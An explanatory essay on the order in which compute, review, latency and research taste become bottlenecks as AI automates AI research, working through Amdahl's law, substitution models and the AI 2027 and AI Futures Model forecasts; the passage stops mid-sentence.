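# The order in which bottlenecks bind as AI research is automated

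## What a binding constraint is and why it moves

AI research and development is the work of building and improving AI systems, including devising training methods, writing and testing software, and deciding which changes go into the next model. People did nearly all of this work until about 2025, but AI systems now do a large part of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025.

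Making code faster to write does not speed up research in the same proportion, because research also depends on choosing experiments, running them on chips, and checking the results. The binding constraint, or bottleneck, is the input whose increase would speed up research most at a given moment if the other inputs stayed the same. Once a laboratory has enough of that input, another becomes the bottleneck. Forecasters disagree about the order in which this will happen.

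### The research loop

An experiment often begins with a small proposed change, such as a new schedule for how fast a model adjusts its internal settings during training. A researcher picks this change over others, and an engineer or an AI system writes and debugs the code. A cluster of chips runs the experiment, perhaps by training one small model with the change and one without. Somebody checks that the code did what the researcher meant and that the difference between the two models is more than noise. The researcher then reads the result and decides what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists much the same steps but counts coding as part of designing the experiment.

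The steps use different inputs. Choosing an experiment takes research taste, which is skill at picking experiments and interpreting their results. Writing, running and debugging the chosen experiment takes implementation labour. If an AI system supplies that labour, it uses inference compute, the computing power it runs on. The trial run takes experiment compute and clock time, or latency. Checking takes review, which is much faster where there is ground truth, a reliable signal that a result is correct, such as a test that the code passes or fails. Deciding what comes next takes research taste again.

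The final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, is outside this loop and can use less computing power than the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and 10% to final runs.

Other authors divide the research loop into fewer stages, which affects what they can predict. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, divides it into implementation and taste, and counts drawing conclusions from results as taste. A forecast based on this split cannot treat review as a separate stage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) divides the loop into execution, review and decision-making, and gives a general rule that once AI does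 most of the process, the steps people still do become the bottlenecks.

### Steps in sequence: Amdahl's law

The simplest account of why a bottleneck moves comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The rule that now carries his name caps the overall speed-up by the share of the work that nobody has sped up. If a step takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

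speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

and however large s becomes, the speed-up stays below 1/(1 − f).

To illustrate with invented figures, a ten-day research cycle might consist of four days of coding, three of runs, two of review and one of deciding. If AI makes the coding 100 times faster, the four days shrink to 0.04, the cycle takes 6.04 days, and research goes 1.66 times as fast. Making the coding only ten times faster would speed up research 1.56 times, and instant coding would speed it up 1.67 times. The hundredfold improvement therefore captures nearly all the gain that faster coding can offer.

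Now suppose review also becomes ten times faster. It takes 0.2 days instead of two, so the cycle takes 4.24 days and the overall speed-up is 2.36. Runs take as long as before, but their share of the cycle has risen from 30% to about half after the first change and 71% after the second.

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies the same formula to chip design. If generating a design takes 20% of the time and becomes 20 times faster, the whole job goes 1.235 times as fast. Even if generation took no time, the limit would be 1.25. Wang uses this example to caution against careless extrapolation and does not claim that 20% is the true share. Wang also warns that steps in real work overlap, which applies equally to the ten-day example. People write the next experiment while the current one runs. Faster coding may then save no time, because the code was already waiting for a reviewer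 or a slot on the cluster.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) restates Amdahl's law with AI agents as the processors and the novel part of the task, which needs human thought, as the part that stays slow. It contrasts this with Gustafson's law, which offers a second way around the limit by using the extra processors to do more routine work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. A laboratory with very fast coders can start many more cycles at once, even if each cycle still takes six days. Whether that helps depends on how much extra work the other steps can handle.

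### Steps side by side: capacity

The measure here is experiments per week instead of days per experiment. In another invented example, a laboratory's coders can prepare 20 experiments a week, its reviewers can check 30 and its cluster can run 50. The laboratory finishes 20 a week, because coding has the lowest capacity. If AI raises coding capacity to 2,000 a week, the laboratory finishes 30 and review becomes the binding constraint. The hundredfold increase in coding capacity has raised output by half. If the laboratory then raises review capacity to 300 a week, it finishes 50 and the cluster becomes the binding constraint.

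If the cluster can run only 25 experiments a week and everything else is as before, raising coding to 2,000 increases output only from 20 to 25. Compute then binds before review, so hiring reviewers doesn't increase output until the laboratory has bought enough chips to run more than 30 experiments a week.

The two laboratories have the same staff and the same AI tools but meet their bottlenecks in opposite orders, because the order depends on their starting capacities. Anyone who forecasts the order is therefore making a claim, perhaps unknowingly, about how many experiments a laboratory's cluster can run compared with how many its people can check.

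Those capacities also shift in response to the bottleneck, which makes forecasting harder. A laboratory that no longer needs people to write code can ask them to check it instead, which raises review capacity without new hires. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think this shift is plausible as AI takes over more of the research loop. The laboratory can also hand review to AI systems, but AI reviewers need inference compute, as AI coders do. If those chips come out of the cluster that runs the experiments, easing the review bottleneck makes the compute shortage worse.

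Wang gives a condition for checking to keep up: the number of candidates per week, times the fraction the laboratory admits to checking, times the average work per check, divided by the number of checkers, must be below one. Ten reviewers who each check three experiments a week have the capacity of 30 given above. Sending them all 2,000 experiments would give them about 67 times the work they can do, so the laboratory has to turn away at least 98.5% of what its AI coders produce before a reviewer sees it. The scarce skill is then picking which 30 experiments are worth a reviewer's time, which is part of research taste. A shortage of review can therefore raise the value of judgement long before judgement itself becomes the bottleneck.

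### Capacity limits and latency limits

The ten-day and weekly examples illustrate different kinds of limit. A capacity limit restricts how many experiments a laboratory can complete in a week, and adding more of the scarce input, such as chips or reviewers, raises it. A latency limit restricts how soon a single result can arrive, which adding more of the same input in parallel does not change.

The three days of runs in the ten-day cycle could reflect either a shortage of compute or steps that must run in sequence. If the experiment spends two of those days in a queue for chips, a bigger cluster would shorten the wait. If it spends all three computing, with each stage of training waiting for the one before, doubling the cluster lets the laboratory run two such experiments at once, but neither finishes sooner. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, calls this property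 serial depth. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he argues that only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each stream of computation. He sees a similar limit on researchers, since a million AI researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the work, learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating effort.

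Latency matters most when each experiment depends on the last. If a laboratory starts fifty experiments on the same morning, none of them can build on the others' results. If each run took three days (an invented figure) and coding, review and decisions took no time, the laboratory could complete about 121 rounds of learning a year, compared with 36 in the original ten-day cycle. Adding chips would not raise that limit as long as each run still took three days.

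### A constraint that tightens by degrees

In the weekly example the bottleneck switches abruptly. At 29 checks a week review is everything, and past 50 it is nothing. Real laboratories have more room to adjust. A team that is short of chips can run smaller experiments, stop failing runs early or think harder before launching one, and in these ways labour stands in for some of the missing compute. Economists describe this partial replacement with a production formula that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research:

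Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute, L is research labour (human or AI) and Y is the pace of progress in AI software. All three start at 1, so a Y of 5 means five times the starting pace. The number α sets the weight of compute relative to labour, and the substitution parameter ρ determines how well labour can replace compute.

If ρ is negative, fixed compute limits the pace of research. As labour L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, leaving Y = [αK^ρ]^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ) × K. With α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and K = 1, this limit is 0.5^(−5) = 32. Without more chips, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast.

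Labour must increase a lot before the pace of research gets close to its ceiling. In the table, compute stays at 1 while labour rises. The last two columns give elasticities, the percentage by which the pace rises when one input rises by one per cent.

| Research labour | Pace of progress | Elasticity of compute | Elasticity of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
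| 1,000 | 10.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 1.00 | 0 |

At the start, one per cent more compute and one per cent more labour raise the pace of research equally. With ten times the labour, compute is the binding constraint by the definition above, but more labour still raises the pace substantially. At a thousand times the labour, doubling labour again lifts the pace from 10.4 to 11.9, while doubling compute instead lifts it to 18. Compute becomes binding gradually as its elasticity rises, so two people who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about the row at which to call compute a bottleneck.

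The result is very sensitive to ρ. The ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1, 4 when it is −0.5 and 1,024 when it is −0.1, and at zero there is no ceiling. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the weekly example, where the scarcer input alone determines output. Published estimates of ρ come mostly from other parts of the economy, and how well they carry over to AI research is disputed. Forethought keeps α at 0.5 and treats it as the less important parameter, but lowering it to 0.3 with ρ still at −0.2 raises the ceiling from 32 to about 411. Labour then stays the binding constraint until there is roughly 69 times as much of it.

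Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its research money as efficiently as it can, each input's elasticity equals its share of the spending. A rising share for experiment compute would then be a sign that compute was becoming a tighter constraint. This test is weaker in practice because spending shares reflect what a laboratory believes about its inputs, and because they found almost no data on what laboratories spend on inference compute for research.

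The formula also leaves out any change in difficulty, and it has no term for latency. Ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a laboratory near its ceiling could slow down even with the same chips and staff. If compute and labour both rise a hundredfold in the formula, so does Y, which cannot be right if each experiment still has to wait three days for the one before.

### A candidate order

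In one proposed sequence, once coding takes little effort, research is limited first by compute, then by review, then by latency, and finally by ideas or ground truth. The likely reasoning is that easier coding produces enough experiments to fill the cluster. If the laboratory buys more chips or uses them better, results arrive faster than reviewers can check them. If AI takes over review too, the limit becomes how long runs take. If runs get shorter, the laboratory is limited by how well it knows what is worth trying and how to tell whether it worked.

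This sequence is a hypothesis, and each link in it can fail. The first link holds for a cluster like the one that runs 25 experiments a week, but with the cluster that runs 50, review binds before compute. The sequence also treats compute as one thing, whereas Cunningham and colleagues separate compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training, and list data as a further possible bottleneck. Placing ideas last is also doubtful, because *TasteVal* defines taste by how far it makes experiment compute go, so that a researcher with twice the taste reaches the same score in half the time on the same hardware. If that is right, better judgement relieves a compute shortage from the first stage, and a laboratory that seems short of chips may be equally short of good ideas about how to use them.

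There is also no agreed ranking of constraints. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) names four frictions that could slow automated research: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time. The paper, written by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, does not put the four in order and says that direct evidence on the last is lacking.

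## AI 2027 and its successors: coding first, then the choice of experiments

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence that December. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement with the calculations behind the scenario, estimates how long it would take to get from automated coding to superintelligence if the company's supply of chips stayed fixed. The median estimate is about a year, with wide error margins. To make it, Kokotajlo and Lifland had to decide what would hold research back at each stage, so the forecast contains an order of bottlenecks, although they never list it.

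### Four milestones

A company has a superhuman coder when 5% of its computing power can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. People still choose the experiments. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole research job, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median one. A superintelligence has a similar lead in every cognitive task.

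Kokotajlo and Lifland give each milestone two numbers. The AI R&D progress multiplier is how many weeks of work without AI help would produce as much progress as one week with it. The human-only time is how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or more chips.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% range) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
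| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | none | April 2028 |

A simulation then converts the human-only time into calendar time, using a speed multiplier that rises from one milestone's value to the next. Nineteen years of human work, at 25 to 250 times the human pace, takes about four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked forecasters from the firm FutureSearch, who estimated a year for the same step.

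The 15% in the top row is the chance that the first superhuman coder is also a superhuman researcher, in which case the choice of experiments never becomes a separate bottleneck. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 55% chance that the missing skills need new training environments, and a 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem, for instance because research is harder to score than code.

### How coding 100 times faster becomes research five times faster

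Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research into implementing experiments and selecting them, and they count interpreting the results as part of selection. They expect AI to master implementation first, because coding data are plentiful and it is easier to judge whether code works than whether an experiment was worth running.

AI 2027 describes a typical month in which one big training run uses most of the company's chips and the rest go to teams that each do about one small run a week. The chips run one team's experiment while another team writes code, so little compute sits idle. A superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster. A factor of 30 comes from the definition of a superhuman coder, and the rest is an allowance for the number of copies and for every copy matching the best coder. Waiting for runs, discussing results and choosing the next experiment stay nearly as slow as before.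 AI 2027 estimates the overall gain by listing what a laboratory could do if coding took almost no time.

| Factor | Estimated effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 |

Flexible prioritisation means temporarily giving the most valuable project all the chips. Today, a team that went from 20% of the chips to 100% might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would idle while the team wrote code. With instant code, it could go about five times as fast. Coders can also rework projects to need smaller runs, and save compute by finding bugs before a run starts and stopping it as soon as the answer is clear. More elaborate experiments test several variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations. The last factor is a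 loss, since copies of one AI system share the same blind spots.

Multiplied together, the ranges give 5.8 (with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10), which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5 and call "just a guess". Amdahl's law would allow a much smaller gain from saved time alone. A hundredfold speed-up in coding would make the whole cycle five times faster only if coding took up about 81% of it. The forecast instead gets to 5 by having extra labour make each chip more productive. Compute is therefore already the constraint in this forecast, and abundant code eases it.

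There are two reasons to doubt the multiplier of 5. First, its largest factor, flexible prioritisation, works only if a team with five times the chips gets its answers about five times sooner, and borrowed chips help much less where latency sets the pace. Second, when Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the same list of factors to the superhuman AI researcher, they got a multiplier of 417, which they thought too high and set aside. They kept the method for the coder, where it gave a believable answer.

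### From 5 to 25

For the superhuman AI researcher they relied on two other methods, which gave 26 and 24.

The 26 starts from a thought experiment. Suppose a digital copy that works 30 times faster replaces every researcher in the company. Research does not go 30 times faster, because for each hour of its own working time a copy has only a thirtieth of the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of their usual speed, and they extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. (The formula in their footnote actually comes to 26%, which would make it nearer 8.)

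They then multiply by 3, because the company would have 30 times as many researchers as well as faster ones. The extra researchers can watch every run, check designs for confounding factors and pursue work that needs few chips, such as theory. They multiply by 2.5 because every AI researcher would be as good as the best human one, and finally by a factor between 0.25 and 0.95 to account for lost diversity.

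The 24 comes from a March 2024 survey of five current and former employees of frontier AI companies. They were asked how fast progress would go if everyone at the company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times as fast and centred on about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the question covered all AI progress, about half of which comes from bigger training runs. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 for skill.

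The polls behind these figures are very small, and Kokotajlo and Lifland call them informal. The largest, on Twitter, had 185 responses, and the median answer was that ten times more compute would make research go between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. The 22% depends instead on how fast research would go with a tenth of the compute. For that they had six data points from a Slack poll of AI safety researchers, two of them from one reply that separated theoretical from empirical work. The median was 60%, which they lowered to 40% because they thought research at frontier companies uses more compute. If they had kept the 60%, the 7 would have been about 14 and the final multiplier about 50.

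The 2.5 is based on estimates from eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median view was that a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best would go 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by people at its median. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root, which gives 2.5, because real companies already employ some of their best people. Both methods use this 2.5, so the agreement between their results, 26 and 24, is weaker support than it seems.

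Beyond 25, the multiplier rises through better choices of experiment. The same friends attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste alone. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. Superintelligence adds a further factor of 8. These gains require taste to improve far beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is room for at least a thousandfold gain, because they see no sign of diminishing returns among the best human researchers.

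### The order this implies, and the missing reviewer

Implementation labour is scarce until the superhuman coder arrives. After that, chips and waiting times limit research, and a laboratory can get more from its chips and time by choosing better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that without better selection, research would hit sharply diminishing returns because of hardware and latency. They assume a fixed supply of chips, so the input that can still grow is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments.

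This order differs from the candidate order of compute, review, latency, and ideas or ground truth. Here compute and latency bind together, and better taste in choosing experiments relieves them as soon as coding stops being the bottleneck. By the forecast's own numbers, however, the gain from better taste is not much larger than the gain from more chips. If a tenth of the compute cuts the pace to 40%, ten times the compute should raise it about 2.5 times, compared with 3.25 times from replacing median taste with the best.

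The AI 2027 forecast has no separate term for human review. Superhuman coders test experiments for bugs before they run, and "elite human scientists" direct teams of agents. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that time spent thinking, analysing and planning "might bite earlier than we expect", but they don't quantify it. The omission follows partly from the definition of a superhuman coder. An agent whose work needs a day of human checking has not finished the task 30 times faster, so it does not qualify. If review were the obstacle in 2027, it would appear in the forecast as a delay in the arrival of superhuman coders, not as a bottleneck after they arrive. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to a laboratory where AI systems write most of the code but people still have to check it.

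### The bet against Amdahl's law

The forecast's multipliers of 250 and then 2,000 seem to conflict with Amdahl's law, which caps the speedup at 100 if just 1% of the work stays at human speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a version of this objection and replied that such a cap holds only if the experiments stay the same. If an AI system chose experiments superbly but did nothing to speed up implementation, which takes half of researchers' time, progress could still more than double because each experiment would be more valuable. In the ten-day cycle used earlier, instant coding makes research 1.67 times as fast. If the experiments were also three times as valuable, research would go five times as fast, even though each cycle still took six days.

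Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, objected that AI research is more than the product of two factors. He argued that it also includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and much else, and that a laboratory will not be able to work around every activity that AI does badly. He also expected AI to become good at choosing experiments well after it becomes good at coding. If so, that skill would arrive too late to support the multiplier of 5, although it could still support the higher multipliers.

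Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2040*, replied that Newman had misread the milestones, because an AI system reaches one only when its weakest relevant skill is good enough. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat people at whatever task would otherwise be the bottleneck, so once it exists, no slow human task is left to limit the speedup under Amdahl's law. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Newman agreed and withdrew the claim that the law would limit progress after each milestone, but added that milestones this demanding might take longer to reach.

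I think Newman conceded less than it appears. The definition moves the obstacle he had placed after the milestone to before it, but doesn't make it easier to overcome. He also still doubted that such speed-ups are possible with nearly fixed supplies of compute, human data and experts. Greenblatt agreed that compute was the important question. He thought much better taste and flawless implementation might make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful, because he thought the median employee of an AI company is probably ten times worse at using compute than the best.

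Newman returned to the first multiplier in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*. He pointed out that progress depends on talent, compute and data, so making talent five times as productive speeds up research much less than fivefold. A fivefold speedup would require automating much more than 80% of the work, or some other advantage such as better taste.

Lifland expects a smaller gap between coding and other skills than Newman does, because a coding project that takes a person months is itself vague, and its intermediate steps are hard to check. An AI system that can manage such a project may already have much of the judgement that research needs. On this view, coding is still automated first, but the choice of experiments could follow soon after.

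### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a new model of timelines and takeoff. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. This milestone is less demanding than the superhuman coder because it does not require being 30 times faster. The model keeps the superhuman AI researcher and the later stages.

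The model calculates the pace of research in three steps. First, it combines human and AI coding labour across many kinds of coding task. These tasks substitute poorly for one another, so a few that AI cannot do hold the total down. Second, it applies diminishing returns to coders working in parallel. By default it takes a square root, so 100 times as many coders contribute ten times as much.

Next, it combines this labour with experiment compute to get experiment throughput, using the production formula introduced above with a substitution parameter of about −0.155. With that value, if compute is fixed, throughput has an upper limit no matter how much labour is added. Compute itself also has diminishing returns.

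Finally, the model multiplies throughput by research taste, so the ceiling on throughput does not limit the gains from better taste. In the model, the gap between a median researcher's taste and that of a one-in-a-thousand researcher is a factor of 3.7. If unlimited coding made a laboratory ten times as fast, for example, replacing its median researchers' taste with one-in-a-thousand taste would make it 37 times as fast.

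The model therefore keeps the earlier order but makes compute explicit. Coding automation speeds up research until experiment compute becomes scarce. After that, additional coding helps less and less, and improvement in taste sets the pace. The timing is uncertain, because the model's 90% range for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the starting pace. At the low end, compute binds almost as soon as coding gets cheaper, while at the high end a laboratory could benefit from more coders for years. The model represents latency only partly, through the discount on parallel coders. Kokotajlo noted at the time that the model assumes experiment compute will be the bottleneck and that he wanted to think more about limits on serial speed.

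Taste may not improve fast enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. With Lifland's median settings, if only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took roughly 30% less time than the one before.

The new model also delayed the superhuman coder by about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031 with Lifland's median settings. He attributes two of those years to a smaller boost from AI before the coder arrives, because the earlier model left out diminishing returns to software research and overstated how much partly capable AI systems help. Another year comes from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and another from revised estimates of other parameters. The last year comes from counting experiment compute as an input, whereas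 the earlier model counted only labour. This suggests that the stages overlap, since scarce compute slows research while people are still writing part of the code.

### The 2026 updates and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and moved Lifland's by a similar amount.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier and added two new methods for dating the Automated Coder milestone. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is currently 2, having weighed estimates ranging from 1.04 in a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, to 4 in a survey of Anthropic staff. He expects the part above 1 to double every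 five months and the Automated Coder to correspond to an uplift of 20. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028. The two new methods gave similar dates to the original one, which extrapolates the length of coding task that AI systems can complete. Kokotajlo finds this encouraging, though all three methods depend on his guesses about the parameters.

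The August update also changed how the model handles the stage after coding. The model now simulates the leading AI system's training run, because a better algorithm doesn't improve an AI system's abilities until someone trains a system with it. This makes takeoff somewhat slower. In his personal forecast, Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the update, gave a 25% chance that a serial bottleneck the model might miss stretches takeoff to at least six months.

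Halstead also raised something close to the missing review term. He thinks the bottleneck for automated coding could be "epistemics and alignment", meaning roughly whether AI systems reason soundly and can be relied on to do what people want. If those qualities improve more slowly than technical skill, he wrote, the growth in uplift may slow too. In early results from P-Zero Research, however, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks where the answer can be checked. Lifland responded by raising his estimate of how fast AI taste improves. If the result extends to research that is harder to check, taste will be the scarce input for less time than the 2025 forecast implied.

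The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the scenario is a proposal and not a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), so its later date is no evidence that research will hit a bottleneck sooner, or that the bottlenecks will bind in a different order. Work on the scenario did affect the group's model, because it prompted them to simulate training runs, partly to predict what would happen if governments limited the compute available for AI development. Such a limit could make compute the binding constraint at any stage, even before coding is fully automated.

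## The case that compute or another weak link binds early

In the AI Futures Model, research taste multiplies what a laboratory's chips can do, so better taste keeps speeding up research after extra coders stop helping. Sceptics of a fast takeoff instead treat even a brilliant AI researcher as another form of labour. They expect chips, or something else labour cannot replace, to limit labour of any quality soon after it becomes cheap.

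### Epoch's argument from experiments

Epoch AI had estimated that a runaway improvement in AI software on a fixed stock of chips would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that effort is probably not the only input, because research also needs data from experiments.

Forethought sets out the sceptic's argument before disputing it. Machine learning is empirical, so researchers have to run experiments to know whether an idea works, and experiments take chips. AI systems can cut the compute each experiment wastes, but once that waste is gone, adding more AI systems doesn't help. Ideas also get harder to find, so the same chips yield less progress each year.

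Part of Epoch AI's evidence is that, among the software fields it has compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each at about three to four times a year. This would also happen if spending on chips and staff were rising quickly together, and Epoch AI concedes that the correlation doesn't show how well researchers could manage without more chips. It adds that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. But it made that point by early 2025, when AI systems wrote far less code than they do now.

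The argument takes its substitution parameter from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.7. This means that when labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to machinery, firms raise their ratio of labour to machinery by only about 0.7%. The substitution parameter is ρ = 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity, which gives −0.43, or −0.4 after rounding. If compute is held fixed and has the same weight as labour, the speed of research can't exceed 2^(1/0.4), or a little under 6 times the starting pace (5 times without the rounding). Ten times the labour makes research 2.4 times as fast, a hundred times makes it 3.9 times as fast, and a thousand times makes it 4.9 times as fast. On these figures, compute binds almost as soon as AI labour becomes plentiful.

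The sixfold ceiling is Forethought's reconstruction of Epoch AI's argument, and it limits how fast software improves. Epoch AI itself claimed that an elasticity of 0.7 would make a software explosion "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency", which is a limit on how far software improves. A limit on speed does not by itself imply such a small total improvement. If software efficiency normally triples each year, a laboratory that progressed six times as fast for one year would multiply it by 3^6, or 729. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore also depends on ideas getting harder to find quickly enough to slow the pace again.

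The ceiling rises to 20 if compute has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and falls to 2.4 if the weight is 0.7. Epoch AI called its evidence low in quality and knew of no good estimate for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) have since tried to make one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Forethought thinks AI laboratories can work around a chip shortage in ways that a factory cannot.

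Even if compute puts a low ceiling on research, that ceiling rises in proportion to a laboratory's chips. Epoch AI responds that research then moves at the speed of chip production, which AI can accelerate only if companies deploy it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably in the industries that supply it. Local politics may also slow data-centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by *The Economist* of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

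### Why the slow tasks come to dominate

Chips are only one input that AI labour might be unable to replace. Economists have a more general argument, based on an observation William Baumol made in 1967. Industries whose productivity grows fast, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those whose productivity grows slowly, such as many services, take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this "cost disease" to automation and concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Runs likewise came to take up more of the ten-day research cycle.

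Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned the argument into a model of a research budget. Research consists of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and the pace of progress is an average of how much the laboratory gets done on each. A parameter θ sets the type of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary mean, so a huge gain on a few tasks can greatly speed up overall progress. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which Amdahl's law also uses, and the tasks with the least progress limit it. Jones and a co-author had earlier estimated θ across hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found about −1 for the median field. They estimated it by comparing teams of people, so the figure may not apply to machines.

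Suppose that machines take a third of the research budget, roughly their share in official US figures, and become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. With θ = −1, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. Cutting a third of the time research takes makes it 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law, and spending the money saved on the remaining tasks makes it 1.5 times as fast again.

The second factor matters for AI research because it depends on a laboratory being able to buy more of whatever is scarce at the going price. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training AI models. If AI made that labour free and chips were the rest of the budget, Jones's formula would give the same 2.25. A laboratory that could not get more chips would be limited to 1.5.

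The share of tasks that AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. The next table keeps machines at a third of the budget and θ at −1, and assumes that AI is infinitely good at every task it does.

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

The last row shows that weak links are compatible with an enormous acceleration, provided that AI takes over nearly everything. Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices at great speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert, and the large gains have to wait until AI has taken over the vast majority of such steps, however long that takes. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes two opposing effects. Additional AI workers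 become less valuable as their number grows, but automating new tasks makes them more valuable again, and the second effect can outweigh the first if automation is fast enough.

Some tasks may always need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in which better technology lets each chip supply more research labour and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, though never to zero. The model includes only inference compute. The paper mentions experiment compute as another possible bottleneck but leaves it out, so the model covers only how AI labour replaces human labour.

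Benjamin Jones expects the gains from superintelligence to differ by field. He allows that it could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but the gain may be modest in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share. AI research doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its products are software, but its laboratories spend on experiments as those in the physical sciences do, so the forecast depends largely on which kind of field AI research is taken to be.

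### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

A weak link limits how fast research can go, but the pace may still rise for a long time before reaching that limit. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and eight co-authors asked when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their model follows a loop. Better algorithms need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so the same training run produces a more capable AI system. The more capable system then helps to find better algorithms. Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, usually by using up the easy ideas. The loop sustains an acceleration if

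E₁ + (E₂ × E₃) > 1

Each E is an elasticity. E₁ is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms are already 1% better, E₂ is the percentage increase in that rate when AI systems are 1% more capable, and E₃ is the percentage increase in the systems' capability when algorithms improve by 1%. E₂ and E₃ multiply because better algorithms make AI systems more capable, which in turn speeds up discovery, so the loop has no effect if either is zero.

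Cunningham and colleagues list five shortages that could weaken it. Three act on E₂, the step from capable AI systems to new discoveries:

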